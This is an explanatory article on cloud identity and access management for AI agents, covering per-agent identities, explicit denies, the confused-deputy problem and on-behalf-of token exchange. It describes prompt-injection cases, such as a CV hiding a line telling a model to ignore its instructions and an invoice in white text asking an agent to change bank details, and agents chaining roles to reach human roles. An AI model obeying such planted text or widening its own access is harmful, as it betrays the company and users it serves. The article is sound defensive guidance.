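# Separate Identities for AI Agents, and Why Agents Must Not Change Their Own Permissions

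## How a cloud platform decides what an agent may do

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent computing power, storage and databases to companies. Whenever a person or program tries to do something on such a platform, such as open a file or shut down a server, an authorisation system checks whether that person or program has permission. AWS and Google Cloud call this system identity and access management (IAM). The authorisation system also controls what AI agents can do in a company's cloud account. An agent here is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Security advice often says that each agent should have its own narrowly limited identity, and that no agent should be able to change what its identity may do or who may use it.

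For example, a company might receive its suppliers' invoices as PDF files in a storage bucket, which is a named container for files on the platform. An invoice agent opens each new file, works out the supplier, amount and due date, and adds them as a row to a table in a payments database. The accounts department later uses this database to pay the suppliers. The agent needs permission to read files in that bucket and permission to add rows to that table.

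The platform treats the invoice agent as a *principal*, which is any identity it can recognise and authorise, whether a person, a role, a service account or an agent identity. An *agent identity* is a principal that belongs exclusively to one agent. A *credential*, such as a password, a key or a temporary token, proves that a request comes from a given principal. A *policy* is a stored document that allows or refuses particular operations on particular resources, sometimes only under certain conditions.

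Cloud vendors use the word *role* for two different things. In AWS's *IAM roles*, a role is an identity that has permissions but no password of its own, and a person or program that takes it on receives temporary credentials. In Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a separate principal. The invoice agent would therefore run *as* a role on AWS, while on Azure or Google Cloud it would run as another kind of principal and *hold* roles.

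An *identity binding* is any record that ties an agent to an identity or an identity to permissions. Google Cloud keeps lists that pair roles with the principals who hold them, and attaches each list to a resource. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes the equivalent, a role assignment, which joins a principal, a role and a scope (the set of resources where the role applies). A *trust relationship* is a binding that specifies which principals or workloads may take on an identity. If the trust relationship for the invoice agent's role names only the service that runs the invoice agent, nothing else can use the role. If someone adds a second program that already has permission to take on roles, that program can read every invoice, even though nobody has changed the role's own permissions.

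### From tool call to answer

The model inside the invoice agent only produces text and cannot access the bucket directly. To read the file invoice-4417.pdf from the bucket incoming-invoices, it writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its inputs. Ordinary code around the model turns the tool call into a request to the platform and attaches the agent's credential.

AWS's *How IAM works* sets out what happens next. IAM first matches the credential to a principal. A request with no valid credential ends there, apart from a few services that accept some anonymous requests. AWS then gathers a "request context", which holds the operation, the target resource, the principal and its policies, the circumstances (network address, time, client software) and facts about the resource such as its tags. From these values IAM works out which policies apply, and within a single account it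 evaluates them by four rules:

- The default answer is no.
- An allow, in a policy on the principal or on the resource, turns the answer into yes.
- If any *permission ceiling* applies, the ceiling has to allow the request too. A permission ceiling is a limit on what an identity can ever do, whatever an administrator grants it later. It grants nothing itself.
- An explicit deny in any policy turns the answer back into no.

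Put as one condition:

**allowed = (some policy allows it) AND (every applicable ceiling allows it) AND (no policy denies it)**

The invoice agent's read passes all three parts. If the agent requests a file in the payroll bucket, the first part fails because no policy grants it access to that bucket. If somebody granted that access by mistake, a ceiling that covered only the invoice bucket and the payments table would still block the request.

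Azure and Google Cloud use much the same logic, though their components differ. Azure checks for denies first and then for grants, and Microsoft's list of steps doesn't include a ceiling. Google presents the order as ceiling, deny, allow, but says its system evaluates all three at once, so the order is only an aid to understanding.

None of these checks covers why the model made the call. The platform receives the same operation, resource and principal whether an accountant asked for the file or a stray sentence in the previous invoice led the model to it. According to a post on the AWS security blog, AWS adds a marker to requests that pass through tool servers it operates, so that a policy can treat an agent's call differently from a person's. The marker shows that the request came through one of those servers, but not why the model made it, and it is absent when the agent runs the same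 command directly in a shell.

### A missing permission and an explicit deny

The invoice agent should not delete invoices, and the company can prevent it in two ways. It can leave the delete permission out of the agent's policies, so the platform refuses the request by default. Or it can write an *explicit deny*, a rule that refuses a request even where another rule allows it. Both have the same effect when first set up.

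The difference between an implicit and an explicit deny matters when someone changes the agent's policies. Suppose the agent starts to fail on certain files, and an engineer in a hurry attaches a ready-made policy that gives full access to storage. If the agent couldn't delete invoices before only because no policy allowed it, it can now delete every invoice the company holds. An explicit deny would still block it. In an example from AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, a policy allows a principal to read IAM settings but denies it IAM reports. When someone later adds a second policy that grants the reports, requests for them still fail. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a page of its design guidance for agents, lists among common mistakes widening an agent's permissions after an access error without asking whether the agent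 should have made the request.

Even if the agent later has a good reason to delete duplicates, a new permission will not override the deny. Someone with authority over the deny has to change it. The protection can also fail, because any principal that can edit the policy containing the deny can remove it.

### Actions on data and actions on permissions

If the invoice agent writes a wrong amount into the payments table, it damages one row, but a principal that rewrites the policy on the invoice bucket changes how the platform answers every later request for files in that bucket, including requests from other principals. The ability to change permissions therefore gives a principal more power than any single permission, since it can eventually gain whatever access those changes allow. There is a formal theory of how far a chain of such changes can extend a principal's access. When an agent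 gives its own identity new access, the change is called a *self-grant*.

Platforms draw the line between the two kinds of action in different places. Microsoft divides Azure operations into a control plane, for managing resources, and a data plane, for using what is in them. Creating a storage account is a control-plane operation, and reading a file in it is a data-plane operation. This division is useful, but it does not separate permission changes from other actions, because many control-plane operations, such as creating a virtual machine, need not change anyone's permissions. Microsoft also warns that a lock against deleting a database does not stop users from deleting its data with queries, so such a lock on the payments database would not stop the invoice agent from deleting any of its rows.

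AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts each service's actions into five levels: List, Read, Write, Tagging and Permissions management. For a storage bucket, fetching a file is Read, deleting the bucket is Write, and replacing the bucket's policy is Permissions management. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes Permissions management actions.

Even in this classification, the Permissions management level omits some actions that can change access. AWS lists tagging a role under Tagging and creating one under Write, but policies can depend on tags. If a policy opens the payroll bucket to any role tagged "finance", a principal that can tag roles can give a role access to that bucket. A rule that blocked only the Permissions management level would not prevent this. An administrator therefore has to check whether each action available to an agent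 can alter a later access decision, which the action's label only partly indicates.

### What sets an agent apart from a script

The standard advice on how much to grant is the principle of *least privilege*, which is that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it down in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), long before cloud computing.

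The principle is fairly easy to apply to a fixed script. If the company had written an ordinary program to process its invoices, a reviewer could read the code, list every call it makes to the platform, and grant those calls. An unneeded delete permission would probably sit unused, since no line of the script deletes anything. With an agent, as AWS's security blog post explains, the reviewer can see from the code which tools exist, but the model chooses at run time which of them to call and on what. It can misread a request or wrongly conclude that live data is rubbish, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent can use every permission it holds, and to limit those permissions to the damage they would accept. For the invoice agent, this means permission to add rows to the table but not to update or delete them, even though a single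 "read and write" grant would be quicker to set up.

The model's choices also depend on the text it reads, and outsiders write some of that text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will process, and the model acts on them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A dishonest supplier could do the same to the invoice agent, using white text on a white page to ask it to change another supplier's bank details.

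The comparison in his title explains why he expects the problem to last. Programs query databases in SQL, and for years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms and got the database to execute them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database can never treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which includes both its instructions and the invoice. Developers can train models to give priority to the instructions, or mark off the outside text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any of them will ever remove the risk. He advises designers to assume that, at worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow, and to rely on safeguards that do not themselves use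 a language model. A platform's permission check is one such safeguard, because it runs in ordinary code and the wording of a PDF cannot change its result.

He also passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive but too strict for the invoice agent. A supplier has no right to write to the payments database, so an agent with only a supplier's privileges could not do its job. The company can come close to the rule by letting the agent add rows that a person must approve before payment, and by keeping suppliers' bank details in a table that the agent cannot write to.

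### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) had permission to write anywhere in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

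A *confused deputy* is a program tricked in this way into using its authority for someone else. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which to use for each file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then write its statistics using its own capability and the debugging output using the user's, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

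The invoice agent is open to the same trick. The supplier cannot write to the payments database, but the agent can, and a line of hidden text may be enough to make it do so for the supplier. Every check on the platform would pass, as at Tymshare. The cure works less well for the agent. Hardy's compiler could distinguish the statistics file from the debugging file and lacked only a way to express that distinction, whereas a model under prompt injection can no longer distinguish the purpose it was given from the attacker's. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. Limiting the agent's permissions still helps, because a confused agent can misuse only the permissions it has.

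### Whose authority the agent should carry

There are three main approaches to controlling what an agent may do on a cloud platform. In the first, the agent has its own identity and permissions. In the second, called *on-behalf-of access*, the agent carries the authority of the user it is working for, through a token that names the user. In the third, the agent gets *session credentials*, which expire automatically and can be narrower than the identity they come from, while rules outside the agent determine what each request may do.

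Vendors combine these approaches. AWS tells customers to set broad limits on the role an agent runs as, to issue credentials for each task that last 15 to 60 minutes, and to pass along the user's identity when the agent acts for a user. In December 2026 it also announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). In July 2026, Microsoft recommended giving each agent a stable identity, with extra privileges only for the duration of a workflow. It added that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or some mixture. It said they often discover this during an incident, when the logs show which tool the agent called but nobody can tell who authorised the call.

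## The case for giving each agent its own identity

AWS and Microsoft both advise against running a new agent under an existing agent's role. Sharing a role is the quickest way to add a second agent to a company's cloud account, since an engineer only has to add any permissions the role lacks. Microsoft instead recommends giving each agent its own principal, with a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why, rather than reusing a service account or sharing a secret among several agents. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, part of the Agentic AI Lens (the company's design guidance for agents), lists among its aims service identities separate from human ones and logs that attribute every action to either an agent or a person.

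Both companies argue that giving each agent its own identity reduces the damage a compromised agent can do and lets each agent's permissions fit its job. They also say that logs can then show which agent acted, and that an administrator can cut off one agent while the others keep running. Both sell products for managing agent identities, so they gain if customers accept this case, but a reader can check much of it by counting.

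### Five agents and one role

Suppose the company with the invoice agent now runs five agents, each of which needs four permissions:

- The invoice agent reads invoice files, reads the supplier list, adds rows to the payments table and moves finished invoices to an archive.
- The payroll agent reads timesheets, reads salary records, adds rows to the payroll table and writes payslips.
- The support agent reads customers' messages, reads their orders, drafts replies and issues refunds.
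- The reporting agent reads sales figures, reads stock levels, writes reports and emails them.
- The backup agent lists databases, creates backups, copies them to a second site and deletes old ones.

None of these permissions overlap, so there are 20 in total. If all five agents run under one role, that role has to hold all 20, because the platform grants permissions to the role, not to the agent using it.

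| | One shared role | Five separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions one compromised agent can use | 20 | 4 |
| Pairs of permissions it can combine | 190 | 6 |
| Agents that stop when an administrator disables its role | 5 | 1 |
| Agents that could have made a request logged under that role | 5 | 1 |

Under the shared role, a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice can try to make the invoice agent read salaries, issue refunds or delete backups. The agent's job doesn't require 16 of the role's 20 permissions. With separate roles, the same attack reaches only the four it does require. In general, if *n* agents each need *k* permissions and none overlap, a compromised agent reaches *nk* permissions under a shared role and *k* under its own. The difference is smaller when agents need some of the same permissions. If one of the four permissions were the same for all five agents, the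 shared role would hold 16 (the common one and three more for each agent).

Some permissions are harmless until an agent combines them. An agent that can read salary records has no easy way to leak them unless it can also send email. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

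The shared role also exposes each resource to more attacks. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. With separate roles, the salary records are at risk only if the payroll agent is compromised, a 2% chance. With the shared role, they are at risk if any of the five agents is compromised, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

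These numbers hold only if the separate roles are narrow. As KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out, an agent with a broad role can use all of that role's permissions, whatever its identity is called. If each of the five roles had all 20 permissions, the logs would be clearer, but one compromised agent could still reach everything. The count also gives deleting a backup the same weight as reading a stock level. Separate roles do not stop agents from passing material to one another. If the support agent reads a note that a compromised invoice agent wrote, instructions hidden in the note may lead the support agent to misuse its own permissions.

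Permissions also tend to grow over time, and a shared role makes this worse. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick. Later the agent's job expands to fixing the problems it finds, so it needs write access, and the team grants more access than it intended. If each agent has its own role, this mistake widens one agent's access instead of the access of all five agents in the example above. Separate roles also let the company design permissions around small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, and use different roles for gathering evidence and making repairs.

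### Stopping one agent and finding it in the logs

If the invoice agent misbehaves under the shared role, disabling the role also stops payroll, customer support, reports and backups, so an administrator might well hesitate to do it on payday. With separate roles, the administrator can disable the invoice agent's role without stopping anything else.

The problem is worse if the agents share a static key, a secret that works until somebody replaces it. AWS warns that if the key leaks, every agent that holds it remains exposed until the company has replaced the key in each one. Shutting down the machine that runs the invoice agent may not help, because an attacker who copied the key can use it from elsewhere. Microsoft therefore advises companies to build a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and to practise using it before an incident.

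A shared role also slows investigations. If a backup disappears, the log shows a role that five agents use, and somebody has to work out from times and network addresses which of them deleted it. With separate roles, the log shows which agent's role was used. A company can also identify agents that share a role by putting each agent's name in the session name, which AWS logs each time a program takes on a role. But the program usually chooses the session name itself, so the name is only as reliable as the program.

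A signed token is stronger evidence. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how a company can distinguish an engineer's own AWS requests from those of an agent running on the engineer's laptop. Coding agents leave identifying details in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code, for example, sets a session ID there. The company's login service can add these details to a signed token, and a new AWS feature carries them into CloudTrail, the AWS activity log. Attribution alone therefore doesn't require a separate role. But Steele assumes that agents generally don't try to hide, which is reasonable for everyday record-keeping but less so when an attacker controls the agent. The agent also keeps all of the engineer's access unless the company writes policies that use these details to limit it.

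A separate identity doesn't guarantee clear logs either. The audit logs in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, do not distinguish agent identities by default. According to Microsoft, an agent identity's operations appear under service principals, the general category for applications, and an agent that has a user account appears as a user. An administrator has to look up the ID from the log to find out what kind of identity it belongs to. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a naming pattern for agent roles, because the tags that mark a role as an agent's do not appear in every type of log entry.

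### From shared keys to managed identities

AWS sorts customers' practice into five maturity levels:

1. **Initial.** Agents use shared keys or static tokens, and some roles serve both agents and people. Permissions are broad, and the company has no permission ceiling, no means of revoking access and no schedule for reviews.
2. **Emerging.** Each agent has its own role, with a consistent name and tags. Credentials rotate, and the logs separate agents from people. The company has written its first least-privilege policies, but permissions often drift away from them.
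3. **Defined.** A central service manages agent identities and tokens. Agents receive short-lived credentials, people sign in through a separate system, and organisation-wide rules help keep agents out of human roles.
4. **Proactive.** When an agent works for a user, its token names that user. Every agent role has a permissions boundary, the AWS permission ceiling for a single role or user. Agents get high privileges only temporarily, and policy changes trigger alerts within moments.
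5. **Optimized.** The company manages identities and permissions entirely through code, compares them continually with actual use, and tests them with simulated attacks.

An agent gets its own role at level 2, but a limit on that role's permissions isn't guaranteed until level 4. A company at level 2 could therefore follow the advice on separate identities and still let a hurried engineer attach a policy that gives one agent full access to the account. The levels also help AWS sell its own product, since the central service at level 3 is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity. AWS gives no figures showing that companies at higher levels have fewer or smaller incidents.

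At level 3, agents may not take on roles meant for people. If the invoice agent could take on an accountant's role, it would have all of the accountant's permissions for the session, and it would no longer be clear from the log whether a person or an agent had acted. AWS lists allowing this as a common mistake, along with *role chaining*, in which an agent uses one role to take on another and so reaches a human role in steps.

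AWS recommends two barriers. The trust relationship on each human role should refuse agents, and a service control policy (SCP), a permission ceiling that an organisation sets for whole accounts, should refuse them again. AWS's suggested SCP amounts to this condition:

**deny if (the request is to take on a role) AND (the caller has an agent tag) AND (the target role has a human-operator tag)**

The SCP still works if somebody edits a trust relationship by mistake. But it depends on both tags, so it doesn't block an agent role if an engineer forgot to tag it or somebody removed its tag.

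### One identity per type, instance or sub-agent

The rule "one identity per agent" does not define what counts as one agent. At the end of the month, the company might run 100 copies of the invoice agent at once. One copy might start a *sub-agent*, a second agent that does part of its work, to check a supplier's tax number.

AWS recommends a role for each agent *type*, so all 100 copies would share a role. Since they do the same job, giving each its own role with an identical policy would not reduce any copy's permissions. Separate identities become useful when the copies handle different data. If each copy processes invoices for a different subsidiary, the company can use separate identities to restrict each copy to that subsidiary's files, so a compromised copy reaches only about a hundredth of them. The benefit for revocation is less clear. If an attacker has taken over one copy, stopping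 all 100 is wasteful, but if the fault lies in instructions they all share, the company wants to stop all of them.

Microsoft requires every agent identity in Entra to come from a *blueprint*, an administrator-approved description of a type of agent. A company using Entra can disable a single identity, or it can disable the blueprint to stop every identity made from it from logging in.

A sub-agent often needs less access than its parent. A sub-agent that checks tax numbers doesn't need to write to the payments table, so running it under the parent's role gives it permissions it should never use. When an agent takes on a sub-agent's role directly, AWS tells customers to include the parent's name in the session name so that the log shows which agent started which. When agents call each other through AWS's runtime service, each runs in its own session, without this link to its parent. The customer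 then has to pass an identifier with each message to reconstruct which agent called which.

The obvious objection to finer division is the number of identities it would create. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, and the vendor Strata Identity, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 a year later. Strata Identity adds that, judging by the answers, respondents were confused about what counts as an autonomous agent. According to Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents*, the research firm Gartner predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028.

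Platform limits could become a problem at that size. In Entra, management platforms from companies other than Microsoft can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when they act with their own permissions instead of a signed-in administrator's. Microsoft also limits such platforms to 250 active blueprints per tenant (one organisation's directory). Together these limits allow 62,500 identities, less than half of Gartner's figure. Microsoft's own platforms are exempt, and customers can ask Microsoft for more. Blueprints may also use no more than 95% of the tenant's overall quota, or 285,000 of the 300,000 objects that an organisation with a verified domain gets by default.

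One identity per *task* would be even harder to sustain. If the invoice agent handled 2,000 invoices a day, it would go through 730,000 identities in a year. Microsoft recommends a stable identity with temporary privileges. The invoice agent would normally be able to read files and add rows. When it had to remove duplicates, it would receive the delete permission for that job and then lose it automatically. The expiry has to be automatic because temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice.

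With *attestation*, a company can tell copies apart without giving each one its own role. The service that runs an agent certifies what it is running, so the agent does not choose its own name. AWS previewed identities of this kind in December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, they let a company distinguish agents that run under the same role, both in its access policies and in CloudTrail. The 100 invoice agents could then keep one role while policies restricted each copy to its own files. The preview covers only two AWS services, one for running software in containers and one for running agents. On 2 December, KBY Technologies could not yet say how the new identities would relate to customers' existing roles.

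### Ownerless and forgotten identities

Creating identities is becoming easier. When a customer deploys an agent on AWS's agent runtime, AWS automatically creates a workload identity for it. But removing an identity still depends on somebody knowing that it is no longer needed. If the engineer who built the reporting agent leaves and the company stops reading its reports, the agent's role may stay active for years with permission to read sales figures and send email.

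In a CSA survey that SecurityBrief US covered, 78% of organisations lacked documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. When an administrator deletes an agent identity in Entra, any user account that belonged to the agent stays in the directory until somebody deletes it by hand. The account can no longer log in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled. Entra also has a preview policy that warns owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

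Separate identities give a company more identities that it might forget to delete, but a shared role is also hard to clean up. If the company retires its payroll agent, it can delete a separate payroll role the same day. If five agents share one role, an engineer has to confirm that none of the other four uses the payroll permissions before removing them, and may prefer to leave them alone. AWS advises against reviewing agents' access annually, as companies do for staff, because an agent's permissions can drift much faster as engineers add tools and change its instructions.

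### What surveys show about adoption

Separate identities are still a minority practice, judging by the surveys of 2026, although companies that sell identity products paid for much of this research. The most direct evidence comes from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a CSA report on an online survey in January 2026 with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, while CSA's staff analysed the answers. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, respondents answered as follows, with more than one answer possible:

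| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These percentages count organisations, not agents, so a company with 99 agents on a shared account and one agent with its own identity could choose both answers. A workload identity might belong to one agent or several. Even for a random sample of 228, the margin of error on the 36% would be about six percentage points either way, and an online survey can be further off.

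The publicity overstated some of the survey's results. Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) leads with the 68% who cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's. That figure includes everyone except the 32% who said they could do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them. Aembit claims that "almost no one owns AI agent identity" because only 9% of respondents named their identity team as responsible, but 68% named the security, development or IT team, and only 9% reported no clear owner.

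News coverage has misreported a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. ITPro reported that 76% of organisations had seen "sharp growth" in non-human identities. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) gives 76% for "growth", without "sharp", and another SANS page gives 75%. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, presents the share of organisations as the size of the increase. The survey drew on more than 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States. Sponsors paid for it, but Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, states that they had no part in its design, data collection or analysis.

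Non-human identities include all kinds of service accounts and API keys, so the 76% is weak evidence about agents. SANS also found that 73% of organisations were deploying "agentic AI or automations that require credentials", which covers many ordinary scripts. The security vendor Rubrik, in its *2026 SANS Report*, gives the 73% as the share deploying "autonomous AI agents". The more relevant finding is that no single control on agents, such as approvals, audit trails or sandboxing, was used by more than 40% of organisations.

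The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) collected 285 responses in September and October 2025 for its survey with Strata Identity, which sells software to manage human and agent identities. Strata reported that 44% of organisations authenticated agents with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords and 35% with shared service accounts, all of which fit the lowest of AWS's maturity levels. CSA reported that only 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents. In another CSA survey, published in April 2026, 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about, and 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The release for that survey lists a press contact for Token Security, an identity security vendor, which suggests that a vendor had a commercial interest in those figures too.

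The largest survey is also the least specific to agents. For *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, and 71% of organisations reported at least one identity-related breach in the past year. Weak management of non-human identities was a root cause in more than 40% of the breaches, according to Apostol's *Sophos 2026 Report Details Escalating Security Threats*. That makes the worry about neglected identities plausible. But none of these figures compares companies that separate their agents' identities with companies that do not, so the case for separation still rests mainly on the kind of counting in the five-agent example.

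A company may give an agent its own identity but not use that identity to decide what the agent can access. When Baron asked how organisations typically determine an agent's access, 18% of respondents said they used the agent's own permissions, and 23% said they used the permissions of the person making the request.

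## The case for letting an agent act with its user's authority

The 23% who base an agent's access on the person making the request apply the rule that an agent serving many people should never reach more than the person asking could alone. This requires sending the user's permissions with each request, so that the database or file store can check them.

Suppose the company adds a chat window to its invoice agent so that employees can ask about suppliers and payments. The finance manager is allowed to read every invoice. A sales representative is allowed to look up a supplier's address but not what the company pays that supplier. If the agent answers everyone under its own identity, which has access to every invoice, the representative can learn the price just by asking, and the agent has become a confused deputy even though nobody attacked it.

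The company could write code that filters the results before the agent answers. AWS warns in *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a design from August 2026, that such a filter is a single point of failure. An attacker who manipulates the agent or finds a bug in the filter can reach all the data, because the credentials behind the filter are broad. Narrowing the agent's own identity doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent that serves both employees needs the permissions for both.

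### Impersonation and on-behalf-of access

In *impersonation*, the agent uses the person's own credentials, so the resource cannot distinguish the agent from the person. A coding agent that runs on an engineer's laptop under her AWS login usually works this way.

In on-behalf-of access, a token names both the agent and the user. Many such tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short signed documents made up of named fields called *claims*. The signature lets the recipient detect any change. If the finance manager asks the invoice agent about a payment, the agent's token might contain these claims:

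| Claim | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | who issued the token | the company's login service |
| `sub` | the subject, whose authority the token carries | finance-manager |
| `act` | the actor, who is using that authority | invoice-agent |
| `aud` | the only service that should accept the token | payments-database |
| `exp` | when the token expires | 10:15 |

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for trading one token for another, calls this arrangement delegation. The agent keeps its own identity, and everyone involved can see that it is acting for the user. The payments database can then check both the finance manager's and the invoice agent's permission to read a row.

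Even when a token names both the user and the agent, the resource may not check both. A database that checks only `sub` will let the agent do everything the finance manager can do. Services also put the agent's name in different places. The standard uses `act`, while the login provider Okta uses `cid`, according to HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS article. In a pattern that AWS describes for its Cognito login service, the agent is in `sub` and the user is in a custom claim, `onBehalfOf`. A database that expected the standard layout would mistake the agent for the user. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a first draft by an independent author, proposes a common layout because the existing standards don't define one.

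A product feature's name is also a poor guide to which design it uses. Descope, which sells login software, explains that under the standard, the design depends on which tokens the request contains. If the request contains only the user's token, the result is impersonation. The login service can name both the user and the agent only if the request also contains a token for the agent.

### How AWS exchanges the tokens

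AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* follows an agent that books meetings in a user's Google calendar. The exchange involves three tokens:

1. The user logs in to a web application and receives a token that identifies her.
2. She asks the agent to schedule a meeting, and the application sends the agent her request together with her token.
3. The agent calls an operation named GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT and supplies its own registered name and the user's token. AgentCore Identity, AWS's identity service for agents, checks the token's signature and expiry. It identifies the user from the `iss` and `sub` claims together.
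4. AgentCore Identity returns a second token, which it ties to this agent and this user. The second token works only with AgentCore's own services, so the agent cannot use it at Google.
5. The agent uses the second token to request access to the calendar. The first time, Google asks the user to log in and consent. Google then issues a third token, which covers only certain calendar actions, and AgentCore Identity stores it in a vault under the agent's ID and the user's ID.
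6. The agent retrieves the third token from the vault and calls the calendar. While that token remains valid, the user does not have to consent again.

The vault releases a token only to the agent and user pair that obtained it, as AWS explains. An agent working for one employee therefore can't fetch a colleague's calendar token, even if the same agent obtained it earlier while working for that colleague. Google's token represents the user, so the vault checks which agent is asking before the request reaches Google.

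Until AWS added token exchange in April 2026, users had to go through a separate consent screen for each service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), the agent can now exchange the user's token, without asking the user again, for a narrower one that is meant for a single service and names both user and agent. This is more convenient, but the user may not notice when an administrator connects the agent to another service.

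All of this depends on proof of who the user is. AWS also lets the calling program put a user ID in a plain header, but *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that the platform does not verify it. If the company's chat application passed on whatever ID it received, a sales representative could enter the finance manager's ID. AWS offers the header for testing and for companies with their own user IDs, but recommends signed tokens in production. It tells customers to limit who may use the header and to add an explicit deny wherever nobody needs it.

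### The Microsoft and Google equivalents

To act for a user in Microsoft Entra, an application sends the login service its own ID and secret, the user's token and the permissions it is requesting. The request must also state that the new token is for use on the user's behalf (agentgateway, 2026). Entra then issues this token for the destination service. The agentgateway software can make the request automatically.

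According to the security firm Compass Security, an agent identity in Entra has no secret of its own, so authenticating takes an extra step. The agent's blueprint uses its own secret to obtain an exchange token for that particular agent, and the agent presents the token in place of a secret. The agent can use permissions that depend on a user only after a person signs in through an application that has access to the agent. Entra also offers "agent users", but these accounts belong to the agents themselves, so an agent that logs in with one does not have an employee's authority.

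Google Cloud's method depends partly on which service the agent is using. When an agent works for a user in an outside service such as Jira or GitHub, the user consents and Google keeps the resulting token in a vault. For Google Cloud's own services, Google lists the agent's own identity as the method. If the company kept its invoices in a Google Cloud bucket and followed this model, Google Cloud would check the agent's permissions but not the employee's. The company would have to enforce the difference between the finance manager's access and the sales representative's somewhere else.

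Google does more than AWS's calendar example to keep user tokens away from the agent. When a company uses Google's agent gateway with its Gemini Enterprise product, the vault encrypts the user's credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has them in readable form.

### A shared agent for sales and finance

The August 2026 design from AWS gives sales and finance staff one assistant for customer information. Sales staff should see contracts, pricing strategies and the sales pipeline, and finance staff invoices, payment records and financial reports. When an employee logs in, the login service writes their department into the signed tokens. AWS's runtime checks the token before any of the agent's code runs and refuses anyone outside the two departments.

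The design protects customer records in DynamoDB, an AWS database, most strictly. The agent's own role cannot read the table at all. The agent has to pass the user's signed token to AWS's credential service, which returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the department as a tag. The table groups its records by department, and the policy amounts to this:

**allow if (the request only reads records) AND (the records' department = the department in the user's token)**

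If an attacker hijacks the agent while it works for a sales employee, the agent can request finance records, but IAM will deny the request. The agent can't change the tag, because it comes from a token that the login service signed. But the agent's code receives that token, so an attacker who took over the running program could also use the tokens of any other employees it was serving at the time.

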